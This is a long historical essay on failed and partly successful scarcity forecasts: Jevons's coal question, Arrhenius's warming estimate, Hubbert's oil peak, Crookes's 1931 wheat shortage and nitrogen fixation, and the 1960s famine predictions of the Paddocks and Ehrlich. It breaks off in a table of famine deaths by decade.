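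The coal owner Henry Hussey Vivian meanwhile asked the Commons for a royal commission. His speech, recorded in Hansard, concentrated on Hull's limit of 4,000 feet, which excluded 24 billion tons in South Wales alone, enough to supply the country for nearly 300 years at the rate of use then. Hull thought deeper rock would be too hot to work. Vivian replied that geologists had measured the heat inside holes in the rock, not where miners would work. In one of his own collieries, 1,200 feet deep, the air warmed by only three degrees on its way through the pit. He also quoted the colliery manager George Elliot, who held that very deep coal was easy enough to work to make up for any extra cost of raising it. In the preface to his second edition, Jevons rejected Vivian's view that deep coal need cost little more. If that were so, he wrote, owners would have sunk more deep pits, but he knew of only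 one deeper than Monkwearmouth in the forty years since work began there.

The commission reported in 1871. According to the historian Charles-François Mathis in *King Coal Rules*, it found that coal would last more than 1,500 years at the 1871 rate of use, and more than 300 years even if use kept growing as before. The second figure can't be right for compound growth, because growth of 3.5% a year for 300 years would multiply consumption about 30,000 times. The Spectator's *The Exhaustion of Coal*, from August 1871, gives 110 years for Jevons's forecast on the commissioners' estimates, and a little under 360 years as the more comfortable figure. The longer figure came from assuming slower growth, and finding more coal added very little to it.

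Even so, the average price of coal at the pit more than doubled between 1870 and 1873, and in February 1873 some 7,000 to 8,000 people gathered in Nottingham to protest. To many of them, the "coal famine" must have looked like Jevons's prediction coming true early. A parliamentary committee blamed a boom in the iron industry and an 1872 law that had shortened miners' hours, and prices fell again in 1874. In 1878, critics at the Statistical Society accused Jevons of helping to cause the famine by encouraging speculators to bet on higher coal prices.

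Governments did nothing to reduce the country's dependence on coal. Mathis attributes this to faith in science and in free trade, and to a feeling that the danger was too distant to justify so large a task.

### What became of the coal

British coal output peaked in 1913 at about 287 million tons. Jevons's growth rate of 3.5% a year would have brought it to 500 million by then, but actual growth since 1861 had averaged about 2.4%. His table gives 2,607 million tons for 1961. According to figures the government gave Parliament (Hansard, 1962), Britain consumed 190 million tons of coal that year. Output was about the same.

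Oil explains less of that gap than one might expect. In 1961 it supplied the equivalent of only 70.8 million tons of coal, and the country's total energy use was 264.3 million tons, a tenth of the figure in Jevons's table. Growth had slowed long before oil took over. Substitution contributed more to coal's later decline. Between 1957 and 1961 coal consumption fell by 8% while oil consumption nearly doubled. Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* concludes that geology affected the cost of coal but was not the main reason production fell. It also says that Jevons failed to foresee how much more efficient the economy would become when energy was expensive, which limits his paradox.

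Jevons correctly predicted that other countries would overtake British coal output, as the United States did around 1900. But he called importing coal to Britain "a commercial impossibility and absurdity", and by the early 2000s Britain bought more coal abroad than it mined. The last British coal power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on 30 September 2024, with a great deal of coal still in the ground. Coal scarcity had therefore stopped being a problem, partly because of slower growth, though people usually credit new fuels.

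### Arrhenius and the warmer climate

The replacement problem came from the coal that people did burn. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how carbon dioxide affects the temperature of the ground. The gas lets most sunlight through but absorbs part of the heat that the Earth gives off. Arrhenius estimated this absorption from an American astronomer's measurements of infrared radiation from the Moon, and then worked out the effect by hand for one band of latitude after another. He found that each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same number of degrees:

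Δ*T* = *S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀)

Here *C*₀ and *C* are the concentrations before and after, and *S* is the warming from one doubling. Arrhenius put *S* at five or six degrees Celsius. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now gives a best estimate of three. Jonah Sinick, who reviewed old forecasts for MIRI, an AI research institute, credits Arrhenius with the equation that scientists still use, though they have kept only its form, not his value of *S*.

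Arrhenius underestimated how quickly carbon dioxide would rise because he allowed for far too little compound growth in the world's fuel use, whereas Jevons had assumed too much for one country. The world was burning about 500 million tons of coal a year in the mid-1890s, and at that rate Arrhenius expected a large rise in carbon dioxide to take thousands of years. By 1908 he had noticed how quickly consumption was growing, but he still wrote of noticeable change over a few centuries. Annual emissions from fossil fuels are now about 25 times those of 1896, having grown by roughly 2.5% a year.

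He also expected the change to be pleasant. He lived in Stockholm and had taken up the question to explain the ice ages, so to him a warmer Earth meant milder weather in cold countries, bigger harvests and protection from another glaciation. Sinick observes that if people had believed this and burned fuel faster to help humanity, they would probably have done harm.

The World Meteorological Organization put the average concentration of carbon dioxide in 2024 at 423.9 parts per million, about 50% higher than before industrialisation. It put that year's average global temperature at about 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 level. A single year can be above or below the long-term trend, so long-term warming has not necessarily reached 1.55°C.

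Arrhenius had the mechanism right, and his estimate of *S* was too high, which should have made him more worried. But the equation gives only the warming for a given amount of gas. To rank warming against other problems, he also needed to know how soon the gas would accumulate and how the warming would affect people, including those in places already hot or close to sea level. The rate of accumulation depended on economic growth, engines and populations, which were outside his field. He judged the effects on people largely by what a warmer climate would mean for Sweden.

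Other scientists had reasons to doubt that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet at all. In 1900 Knut Ångström reported an experiment in which changing the amount of carbon dioxide in a tube made little difference to the heat it absorbed. He concluded that the air already held enough of the gas to absorb nearly all the heat it could. He mistakenly treated the atmosphere as a single layer. Physicists took decades to work out that heat escapes to space from the thin air high up, where more carbon dioxide still makes a difference. The problem that would replace the fear of running out of coal had thus been described in print while coal use was still spreading, but as a benefit, and many scientists at the time thought the effect too small to matter.

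### Hubbert's peak and shale

Oil took over much of coal's work, and then people feared running out of oil. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, forecast that American oil production would peak between about 1965 and 1970. His method, as *Multiscale Analysis and Optimisation of Photosynthetic Solar Energy Systems* (2014) describes it, fits an S-shaped logistic curve to all the oil that a region has produced so far:

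*Q*(*t*) = *U* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*ₘ)))

*Q* is cumulative production, *U* is the total the region will ever yield, and *k* is the early rate of growth. Annual production is the slope of this curve. It is steepest at the date *t*ₘ, when producers have extracted half of *U*, and the decline mirrors the rise. Geologists have to supply the value of *U*. Hubbert tried 150 and 200 billion barrels, which is why he gave two dates. With *k* at about 6%, a third more oil delays the peak by only about five years, for the same reason that extra coal made so little difference to Jevons.

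American oil output peaked in 1970. *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK* (2014) calls the forecast surprisingly accurate, and for almost forty years nothing contradicted it. *Energy Realpolitik* (2008) reported that American production had fallen from about 10 million barrels a day to half that, and that most expert studies expected world output to decline significantly within 15 to 30 years. It also mentioned horizontal drilling among the techniques that might change this outlook.

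Drillers learned to extract oil from shale and similar dense rock by running wells sideways through it and cracking it with water and sand under high pressure. *Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption* (2016) reports that American production of this "tight" oil rose from 0.2 million barrels a day in 2007 to 4.2 million in 2014. The paper concluded that tight oil production had peaked in the summer of 2015 and would decline over the next two years. Instead, total American crude production passed its 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024, with well over half of it from tight rock.

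Hubbert's method is still in use. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a logistic curve to the oil Americans have produced by fracturing and puts the midpoint in February 2021, give or take a year and a half. On that curve, output should have been falling by late 2022, but it rose in both 2023 and 2024. The paper calls its fit excellent, but a close fit to past output does not establish how much oil is still to be produced. The paper's own estimate of the final total has a margin of 30% either way.

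Hubbert's forecast held for the kind of oil that drillers could reach in 1956. Conventional production in the older American fields never regained its 1970 level. But he could not derive a fixed value for *U* from geology alone, because the amount of oil worth extracting depends on prices and techniques. Extracting oil from shale has increased both *U* and the amount of carbon available to burn.

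### How *The Limits to Growth* became a failed prophecy

*The Limits to Growth* appeared in 1972, shortly before oil shortages became a major public concern. It drew on a computer model of the world's population, industry, food, resources and pollution, built by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The book has a reputation for having wrongly predicted that the world would run out of oil and metals by the 1990s.

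That reputation depends largely on one table, which gives three lifetimes for each resource. Known oil reserves would last 31 years at the current rate of use, 20 years if use kept growing by 3.9% a year, and 50 years if use grew at that rate but reserves were five times as large. Jevons used the same arithmetic for coal. In 1989 the journalist Ronald Bailey wrote in Forbes that the book had predicted petroleum would run out in 1992, the year reached by adding the 20-year figure to 1972. He kept the condition about growth but left out the estimate with five times the reserves. Oil companies add to known reserves as they explore, so the 20-year figure was not a prediction of when oil would run out.

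Sinick shared the usual view of the book before he read it. Its authors were young and had no record in long-range forecasting, and he assumed they had overlooked Julian Simon's point that people find substitutes for scarce resources. He found instead that the book discussed substitutes at length and made few unconditional claims. Its core claim was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. He concluded that both critics and defenders had misrepresented the book, and that it made no significant prediction that had turned out wrong.

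The critics have a good reply. In their 1972 New York Times review, Passell, Roberts and Ross complained that the model turned arbitrary assumptions into conclusions that sounded scientific. They thought it allowed far too little for technical progress and for rising prices, which push people to use less of a scarce material. Sinick's defence does not answer this, because a carefully worded conditional claim can still rest on a poor model. The claim about 2100 has escaped refutation so far partly because the date is a long way off. The Limits to Growth also made a forecast, although not the one Bailey attributed to it, when it called a sudden decline in population and industry the "most probable" result of continued growth.

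*The Limits to Growth* extrapolated the trend in atmospheric carbon dioxide to about 380 parts per million in 2000, when the measured figure was about 370. But in the standard run of the book's model, growth ends because resources run short, and pollution is a lesser problem.

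## The wheat shortage forecast for 1931 and nitrogen from the air

Britain had been worrying about running out of coal, but in September 1898 William Crookes told the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Bristol that running out of the nitrogen compounds that feed crops mattered far more. *The Wheat Problem* (Crookes, 1917) reprinted this presidential address almost unchanged and added a chapter on what had happened since. More than a quarter of the address was about nitrogen and how chemists could supply it, though people mostly remember it for forecasting a wheat shortage in 1931.

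### How Crookes arrived at 1931

Crookes began by counting "bread-eaters", the people of Europe, North America and the European settlements elsewhere who lived mainly on wheat. Their number had grown from 371 million in 1871 to 516.5 million by 1898. Each needed about 4.5 bushels of wheat a year, including seed for the next crop, so together they needed 2,324 million bushels. The harvest of 1897–98 had yielded only 1,921 million. Crookes thought that grain left over from earlier good harvests had hidden the shortfall, and that little of this grain remained.

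He then went through the wheat-growing countries to see how much more land they could plough. The United States had no suitable prairie left and would have to import wheat within a generation. Russia could export only because its peasants went hungry. Most of Siberia was too cold. Canada might have 12 million acres under wheat in 25 years, and Argentina would never have more than 30 million. He estimated that all countries together could add about 100 million acres.

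| | 1898 | 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Bread-eaters (millions) | 516.5 | 746.5 |
| Wheat needed (million bushels) | 2,324 | 3,357 |
| Land under wheat (million acres) | 163 | 263 |
| Crop at 12.7 bushels an acre (million bushels) | 2,070 | 3,340 |

The forecast shortage for 1931 was 17 million bushels, or half of one per cent of what people would need. No one could measure the world's harvest that closely. Demand would overtake supply that year if the land ran out and yields stayed the same, and by 1941 the bread-eaters would need another 330 million bushels.

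Crookes was inconsistent about whether he was forecasting a shortage or warning of one. In the 1899 preface to the first edition, he called his claim a warning and not a prophecy, and said it held only under "present conditions of heedless culture". Yet in Bristol he had invited anyone who attended the Association's meeting thirty years later to judge his "forecasts". The date is best read as a conditional projection, since he expected chemists to prevent the shortage, but his limit of 100 million acres was a forecast.

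He was also worried about bread-eaters in particular rather than world hunger in general. He knew that most people lived on rice, maize or millet, but he believed that only wheat properly nourished "muscle and brains", and he feared that "the great Caucasian race" would lose its lead without it. Although he ended by recommending bananas, he therefore gave little weight to the possibility that bread-eaters might switch to other foods.

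### Why wheat needed nitrogen

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Nearly four-fifths of the air is nitrogen, but its atoms are joined in pairs so tightly that plants cannot use them. The nitrogen must first be "fixed", or combined with hydrogen or oxygen in a compound that roots can absorb. Lightning fixes a little, and bacteria fix more, including some that live in the roots of clover and beans. Each harvest removes fixed nitrogen from the field, and yields fall unless the farmer replaces it.

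Crookes judged most of the known sources of nitrogen inadequate. Guano, the droppings of seabirds, had almost run out. Europe's gasworks made only 400,000 tons of ammonium sulphate a year as a by-product. Farmers could grow clover and plough it in, but soil that bore clover too often became "clover sick". British towns flushed fixed nitrogen worth £16 million a year into the sea, and nobody had found a good way to use sewage to grow wheat. That left sodium nitrate from the rainless plains of northern Chile, which exported about 1.2 million tons a year.

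He used results from Rothamsted, an experimental farm north of London, to work out how much nitrate the world would need. One field there had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without manure. Over the next thirteen years, with 560 pounds of nitrate an acre each year and some other minerals, it averaged 36.4 bushels. That is one extra bushel for about 23 pounds of nitrate. Raising the world's average from 12.7 bushels to 20, which would meet the demand of the early 1930s without any new land, would take about 12 million tons of nitrate a year. Chile's deposits might last fifty years at the 1890s export rate, but no more than four at 12 million tons a year.

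Crookes's calculation is rough. He credited the nitrate with the whole gain, though the other minerals probably contributed. But the first pounds of fertiliser usually do more good than the last, so a light dressing might have worked better than he assumed. With either correction, the Chilean deposits would still have run out before long.

Crookes therefore asked chemists to fix nitrogen from the air and proposed a method. In 1892 he had shown the Royal Society that a strong electric current could make air burn, which joins nitrogen to oxygen and leads to nitric acid. Using a colleague's laboratory measurements, he estimated that a ton of nitrate made with electricity from Niagara Falls would cost £5, compared with £7 10s. for Chilean nitrate.

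Crookes also claimed, wrongly, that Niagara alone could power production of all 12 million tons without losing much of its flow. By his own figure of 14,000 kilowatt-hours a ton, this would take about 19 million kilowatts running day and night, and today's power stations on both banks of the Niagara can generate only about 5 million. He was right about what chemists needed to do, but the method he chose used far too much electricity to do it on that scale.

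### The critics and his answers

The Rothamsted field belonged to John Lawes, who ran the experiments with Henry Gilbert, and the two were among the first to disagree with Crookes. In *The world's wheat supply*, a letter to The Times of 2 December 1898, they accepted his number of bread-eaters but disputed his limit of 100 million acres. The Nature article *Science and Food Supply* (1930) reports that they did not share his anxiety. Others objected that the amount of wheat land depends on the price of wheat. Low prices had driven land out of cultivation in old countries and discouraged settlers in new ones from ploughing more, so higher prices could be expected to reverse this.

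Edward Atkinson of Boston went furthest, writing that the United States had 64 million acres of good wheat land lying idle and would contract to supply Britain for thirty years at a dollar a bushel. Crookes answered in 1917 that American harvests had stayed at about a fifth of the world's total for three decades. He described settlers on the dry western plains who had mortgaged their farms, lost crop after crop and gone back east, so that 37 counties of western Kansas lost 45% of their people between 1888 and 1898. Those failures show how Atkinson could overrate the land, but not how much wheat American farmers would have grown at a guaranteed dollar a bushel.

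There was a similar dispute about Canada. Rural World's *The Wheat Problem* attributes a reply about Canadian wheat lands to Sydney Roper, who reportedly worked on the subject for the government in Ottawa. Crookes later noted with satisfaction that Canada had reached 6 million acres of wheat in twelve years, as he had estimated. But he had also forecast a maximum of 12 million acres in 1923, and Canada reached 13 million in 1915.

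The statistician Giffen reviewed the book in Nature in 1899, in a piece also titled *The Wheat Problem*, and thought its general idea "by no means novel". Malthus had applied it to food and Jevons to coal. The Spectator made the comparison with coal within days of the address, and guessed that things would again turn out better than predicted. Crookes also had supporters. The book's first edition included chapters by a Kansas wheat statistician and by the chief statistician of the US Department of Agriculture, and a New Zealand newspaper's review, *The Wheat Problem* (1900), judged that he had refuted his opponents "at every point".

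In 1899 Crookes said that he could not materially change his estimates, but by 1917 he conceded that his critics had been right on some points. Sir Henry Rew, a British food statistician who wrote the closing chapter of the 1917 edition, went further and said that wheat growing had already expanded beyond Crookes's limit by 1914. Rew's comparison seems to be flawed, because his total of 273 million acres covers the whole world, while Crookes had left out about 40 million acres in India, North Africa and western Asia. Without those acres, farmers had added about 70 million of the 100 million acres that Crookes thought were still available, but they had done so in half the time he expected.

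The expansion of wheat land during the First World War supported the argument about prices. Between 1914 and 1915 the United States, Canada, Australia, India and Argentina increased their wheat land by 14 million acres, or 12%. The supply of wheat land, like the supply of oil in Hubbert's case, did not depend on nature alone.

It is doubtful that the wheat shortage was ever treated as a priority. Newspapers as far away as New Zealand discussed it, but Crookes's address did not lead to a royal commission, as Jevons's book had. The commission on food that reported in 1905 dealt with wartime supplies. According to Rew, the British "receive prophecies of disaster with avidity, forget them with equal alacrity".

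### From Haber's laboratory to Oppau

Norwegian engineers built Crookes's method into a working industry from 1905, using an electric arc and cheap power from waterfalls. A German process soon overtook it. The physical chemist Fritz Haber combined nitrogen directly with hydrogen to make ammonia, which farmers can use as fertiliser or chemists can turn into nitrate:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means that the reaction runs both ways. Ammonia forms from the two gases and also breaks down into them, and the amounts stop changing when the two rates are equal. Forming ammonia releases heat, so a cooler mixture ends up with more ammonia. But at low temperatures the nitrogen molecules rarely split, so the reaction barely proceeds. Heating speeds it up but breaks down most of the ammonia. Discover's *The Nitrogen Bomb* reports that at around 1,000°C Haber converted only about 0.0048% of the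 nitrogen.

High pressure helps because the reaction turns four molecules of gas into two, and squeezing the mixture favours the side with fewer molecules. A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. Nitrogen molecules split much more easily on the surface of certain metals, so with one of these as the catalyst, the reaction runs fast enough at about 500°C, where more of the ammonia survives than at higher temperatures. The catalyst helps the gases reach their final balance sooner but does not change that balance. Even at 150 to 200 times atmospheric pressure, each pass over the metal converts only a small part of the gas. Haber therefore cooled the mixture until the ammonia turned liquid, drained it off and sent the remaining gas round again.

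In July 1909 Haber demonstrated a table-top version to Carl Bosch and Alwin Mittasch of the chemical company BASF. The apparatus failed at first. According to Discover, Bosch had left and Mittasch was about to go when ammonia began to drip from the tube. Haber had found that osmium and uranium both worked as catalysts, but osmium was extremely rare and impurities easily spoiled uranium. Mittasch's team tested thousands of mixtures and settled on iron with small amounts of other oxides, a catalyst that was cheap and lasted.

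Bosch had to build reactors that would not burst. Hot hydrogen under pressure drew the carbon out of steel and made it brittle, so his first tubes failed within days. He lined the steel with soft iron, which contains little carbon, and drilled small holes through the outer wall so hydrogen that leaked through the lining could escape harmlessly. The first full-scale plant opened in September 1913 at Oppau, next to BASF's works on the Rhine, four years after the demonstration. Crookes wrote in 1917 that the process's chief advantage was not needing cheap electricity.

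Discover presents all this as a response to Crookes's 1898 call. He described the goal before anyone reached it, but that does not prove that he caused the work. Haber took up the reaction after a Viennese chemical firm asked him about it, and German chemists had their own reason to look for a substitute, because Germany bought about a third of Chile's nitrate. The work on ammonia was still directed, since the people who did it were trying to replace a scarce fertiliser.

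### The glut of 1931

The British Association met in London in September 1931, so its members could judge Crookes's forecasts more or less as he had asked. Russell (1931), in *The Changing Outlook in Agriculture*, told its agriculture section that the world now grew far more food than it could sell. American farmers received an average of about 39 cents a bushel for that year's wheat, compared with about $1.04 for the 1929 crop. A US government agency that had tried to support the price held more than 250 million bushels in mid-1931, about fifteen times the shortage Crookes had calculated. The Depression had cut what people could pay, so the price alone does not prove there was too much wheat. But British farm prices had begun to collapse soon after the First World War, long before the Depression, and Russell blamed the collapse on production outgrowing demand.

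Russell, who directed Rothamsted, called Crookes's figures "remarkably accurate" and said the world would have been starving if science and farming had stood still. He gave most of the credit to plant breeders and engineers. Wheats that resisted rust, frost or drought had opened up the Canadian prairies and dry parts of Australia. Tractors and combine harvesters allowed one family to farm 640 acres profitably, where 160 had been the normal size. He added that nitrogen from the air had seemed a fantastic idea in 1898 and was now the chief source of supply.

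Nitrogen from the air had become the chief source of nitrogen fertiliser, but most of the extra wheat in the glut must have come from extra acres. Crookes had wanted fertiliser to raise the average yield from 12.7 bushels an acre to 20. *Food from Air* (1930), in New Zealand's Evening Post, put the world average at about 13.5 bushels and said that it had hardly changed in forty years. If Crookes had been right about how little land was left for wheat, a yield of 13.5 bushels would have postponed his shortage by only about five years.

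The world's wheat harvest was already growing before the Oppau ammonia plant opened. By Crookes's later figures, it grew by 43% between the 1880s and the first decade of the twentieth century, while the area under wheat grew by 26%. New land therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the increase, and synthetic ammonia for none of it. Later, trucks and tractors replaced horses, which freed land used to grow oats for other crops. Rew had noted in 1917 that motor traction would reduce the demand for oats.

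A world average can hide some of fertiliser's effect. *Food from Air* points out that nitrogen had raised yields in some countries, while cheap machinery had made it worthwhile to farm poor, dry land in others, and that the two roughly cancelled out. Germany's wheat yield, for example, had risen from 19 to 29 bushels an acre by 1901–10, though its farmers were then buying nitrate from Chile. There was also too little fertiliser for what Crookes had in mind. His 12 million tons of nitrate contain about 2 million tons of nitrogen. In 1928 farmers worldwide used only about 1.5 million tons of nitrogen, much of it on crops other than wheat, such as sugar beet and potatoes. Only about half of the world's fixed nitrogen came from synthesis that year.

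Synthetic nitrogen mattered more later. The world's wheat yield was about 16 bushels an acre in 1961, when the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's figures begin. It passed Crookes's figure of 20 in the later 1960s and is now above 50. Farmers now use about 110 million tonnes of synthetic nitrogen a year, about seventy times the 1928 total, on varieties bred to make use of it. Those varieties helped prevent the famines forecast in the 1960s, but they came a generation too late to help in 1931.

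Crookes misjudged how much land could grow wheat, but he was right that fixing nitrogen from the air would raise yields. People who cite him as proof that chemistry saved the world from famine in 1931 usually overlook his error about land, and people who dismiss him as a false prophet overlook that he identified the remedy. The research he called for was useful mainly because it met a demand he had not tried to forecast, from a population far larger than the 746.5 million bread-eaters in his forecast.

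### What the new nitrogen did

Estimates of how many people depend on synthetic nitrogen compare actual harvests with what the same land would yield without it. The energy and environment scholar Vaclav Smil put the share at about 40% of humanity around the year 2000, and Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put it at 48% in 2008. If the share is still about half, some four billion people depend on synthetic nitrogen. The estimates assume that diets stay the same, and a world that ate less meat or wasted less food would need less of it. Crookes had foreseen that the laboratory could prevent starvation, but he was thinking of wheat for people of European descent. China and India now use roughly two-fifths of the world's nitrogen fertiliser, much of it on rice.

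The first problem to replace the wheat shortage was explosives, which need fixed nitrogen just as fertiliser does. In 1914 the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, but chemists at Oppau and elsewhere learned to turn ammonia into nitric acid, from which factories made explosives. Crookes passed on an estimate that German output had grown tenfold since 1913, to 300,000 tons of ammonia a year. Without that ammonia, Germany would probably have run short of ammunition, food or both well before 1918. Discover claims that neither world war could have happened without commercial nitrogen fixation. That is hard to believe of the First World War, since Germany's generals had planned for a short war and the Oppau plant was less than a year old when the fighting began.

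Crookes knew about the connection in 1898, but he objected that explosives wasted good fertiliser. He calculated that a large naval battle would release as much nitrogen as 2,300 tons of nitrate contain, and he listed the end of gunpowder among the results of a nitrogen shortage. He did not discuss what a blockaded country might do with an unlimited supply. Lord Rhondda, Britain's wartime food controller, wrote in his introduction to the 1917 edition that the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had worked on making nitrates from ammonia because he foresaw such a blockade. Fertiliser can also explode. A store at Oppau blew up in 1921, killing more than 500 people, and the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 consisted mostly of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil.

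Water pollution took longer to appear. Crops take up only about half of the nitrogen that farmers apply. Rain washes part of the rest into rivers and then the sea, where it feeds algae. When the algae die and sink, bacteria decompose them and use up the oxygen in the deeper water, and animals that cannot swim away suffocate. Scientists have counted more than 400 of these "dead zones" along the world's coasts. The one in the Gulf of Mexico, where the Mississippi carries runoff from Midwestern farms, covered about 4,400 square miles in the summer of 2025 and a record 8,776 in 2017. Phosphorus and sewage contribute too, but evidence from the Black Sea suggests that fertiliser matters a good deal. Discover reports that the Black Sea's dead zone shrank appreciably after the Soviet economy collapsed and farmers there could no longer easily get fertiliser.

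Crookes described the beginnings of this problem in 1917. A fallow plot had lost 120 pounds of nitrogen an acre between September and February, as much as 7 hundredweight of sodium nitrate contains. He recommended sowing a quick-growing crop to hold the nitrogen in the soil, which is still standard advice for keeping nitrate out of rivers, but he saw the loss only as a cost to the farmer. *Food from Air* came even closer in 1930. It raised the question of what happened to the dissolved nitrogen that rivers carried into the sea, then turned to how much of it came back to land as fish. Like Arrhenius with his milder winters, these writers described part of the mechanism but saw either a waste or a possible benefit.

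Nitrogen fertiliser also affects the atmosphere. Making ammonia takes about 2% of the world's energy, mostly from natural gas and coal. Soil bacteria then turn some of the fertiliser into nitrous oxide. This gas damages the ozone layer and, over a century, warms the planet about 273 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Its concentration reached about 338 parts per billion in 2024, a quarter above its pre-industrial level, and agriculture produces roughly three-quarters of the nitrous oxide that people emit. Crookes could hardly have warned anyone about this, because nobody detected nitrous oxide in the atmosphere until the late 1930s, some twenty years after his death.

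## Population, from famine forecasts to falling birth rates

Crookes had worried about Europeans running short of bread. By the mid-1960s the world's population was more than three billion and growing by about 2% a year, and fears of famine now centered on Asia. Drought ruined India's harvests in 1965 and 1966. In 1966 the United States shipped nine million tons of wheat to India, a quarter of the American crop.

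### The Paddocks and Ehrlich

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, predicted that a "Time of Famines" would be well under way by 1975. According to *A Matter of Fertility*, by the statistician Trumbo, they reasoned that poor countries had fast-growing populations and stagnant farms, and could not pay for the imports they would need. Of the four big wheat exporters, only the United States had ever given wheat to the hungry. American farmers could not feed everyone even if they ploughed every acre, so the US government would have to choose whom to save.

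The Paddocks proposed to choose which countries should get food by triage. When casualties outnumber doctors, army surgeons treat only the men whom treatment can save, and leave aside those who will die or live regardless. According to World Socialism's *Threat of Famine*, the Paddocks judged India, Egypt and Haiti hopeless, expected Libya and Gambia to manage alone, and wanted food to go to Pakistan. Trumbo disliked their statistics, particularly a graph in which food per person fluctuates until 1965 and then falls steeply in a projection. But he thought the plain figures were disturbing enough on their own.

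Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, went further in *The Population Bomb* (1968), which opened with the sentence "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent "a substantial increase in the world death rate". He expected at least 3.5 million people to starve in 1968, a "mere handful" compared with the numbers a decade later.

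Ehrlich knew the difference between a forecast and a conditional projection. He calculated that a population doubling every 37 years would reach 60 million billion in about 900 years, but called the assumption of continued growth at that rate absurd. He forecast famines, however, unconditionally. He admitted he could not guess their exact scale, then added, "But there will be famines." Since he had also ruled out rescue by any crash programme, nobody can defend the forecast as a warning that led people to prevent the famines.

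Experts agreed with him. Raymond Ewell did not see how India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. Louis Bean put the odds at two to one that Indian grain harvests would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. The next three harvests were about 94, 99.5 and 108 million tons.

### A priority for governments and foundations

Ehrlich's book sold slowly at first. It went on to sell more than two million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's television show more than twenty times, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. The geographer Desrochers points out that the book was only the latest in a long line of such warnings.

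American leaders had already put hunger and population growth among their top priorities. John D. Rockefeller 3rd founded the Population Council, which promoted research on birth control, in 1952. President Lyndon Johnson called for a war on hunger, and released grain to India a month or so at a time to press its government on farming and birth control. Congress set aside $35 million for family planning abroad in 1967, and President Richard Nixon sent it a special message on population growth in 1969. In October 1974 a report for a House agriculture subcommittee, quoted in Religion Online's *The Ethics of Triage*, still raised the possibility that Americans would one day have to take part in "Food Triage".

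### Short wheat and short rice

Tall wheat given plenty of nitrogen grows heavy ears, and its stems fall over before harvest. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder who had worked in Mexico since 1944, crossed Mexican wheats with descendants of Norin 10, a short Japanese variety. Norin 10's dwarfing genes weaken the plant's response to gibberellin, a hormone that lengthens stems. A shorter stem can hold up a heavy ear, and the plant puts more of its growth into grain and less into straw. Borlaug also raised two generations a year at Mexican sites with different altitudes and day lengths, so the lines that survived at both would grow almost anywhere. In 1966 the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, financed by the Ford and Rockefeller foundations, released a short rice called IR8. IR8 is short because of a different gene, which makes the plant produce less gibberellin.

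In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, Borlaug (1970) called the new seeds the catalyst of the Green Revolution and chemical fertiliser its fuel. Each kilogram of nitrogen had added ten kilograms of grain to a crop of the old tall wheat, but added 20 to 25 or more to the new wheat. Farmers also needed irrigation, credit and a guaranteed price, and governments that provided these got quick results.

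Dwarf wheat raised yields first in Mexico. The country imported half its wheat in the mid-1940s, according to EBSCO's *Borlaug Receives the Nobel Prize for His Work on World Hunger*. Its average yield doubled within seven years of the dwarf varieties' arrival. India imported 250 tons of Mexican seed in 1965 and 18,000 tons in 1966, and Pakistan imported 42,000 tons in 1967. Between the record harvest of 1965 and the 1970 harvest, wheat production rose from 4.6 to 8.4 million tons in Pakistan and from 12.3 to 20.0 million tons in India.

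Indian government statistics show that the average wheat yield rose by about a third over those five years, from roughly 910 to 1,210 kilograms a hectare, while farmers sowed about a quarter more land with wheat. New World Encyclopedia's *Norman Borlaug* reports that yields in the two countries nearly doubled, which must be a mistake for production, though even production did not quite double. The larger gains came later, as the seeds spread beyond the best irrigated districts.

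The forecasters knew about the new wheat. Ehrlich mentioned it as a hopeful sign that nobody could yet evaluate. *On the Survival of People and Nations* (Partridge, 1980) quotes the Paddocks writing that Borlaug's progress in Pakistan "is assured". In the spring that *The Population Bomb* came out, India harvested 16.5 million tons of wheat, by far its largest crop until then.

Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 what would have happened if developing countries had gained no improved crop varieties after 1965. By 2000, people there would have eaten 13 to 14% fewer calories, and 6 to 8% more of their children would have been malnourished. The estimate implies a great deal of hunger spread over decades, but it does not show that hundreds of millions would have starved in the 1970s without Borlaug's work.

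The new crops also replaced one problem with another, the depletion of groundwater. Borlaug proudly told his audience that Indian farmers had sunk 70,000 private tube-wells in a single season. India now pumps more groundwater than any other country, and the water table under much of Punjab, where the new wheat did best, has been falling for decades.

### The famines that came

For a while Ehrlich seemed to be right. In the mid-1970s Time described famine across Ethiopia and the Sahel and the risk that one poor harvest could bring mass hunger to India. Time's *What to Do* reported rising death rates in parts of Central America, Africa and rural India. By then, William Paddock had become less exact about when the famines would come. In January 1970 he told a Milwaukee audience that they would come "sooner or later" (The Milwaukee Journal, *World Faces Big Famine, Expert Says*, 1970). When Paddock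 and Paddock (1976) reissued their book as *Time of famines*, the title no longer included the year. Ehrlich moved his own deadline to "the 1970s and 1980s" in a revised edition.

Nobody keeps an official count of famine deaths, and estimates for a single famine can differ tenfold. Adding up mid-range estimates for the larger famines gives a rough total.

| Decade | Famine deaths, very roughly | Where most people died |
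|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 15 to 20 million | China, Biafra |
| 1970s | 2 to 4 million | Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia |
| 1980s | 1 to 2 million | Ethiopia, Sudan |
| 1990s | 1 to 3 million | North Korea, Somalia |
| 2000s | under 1 million, leaving out disputed deaths in Congo's war | Sudan, Ethiopia |
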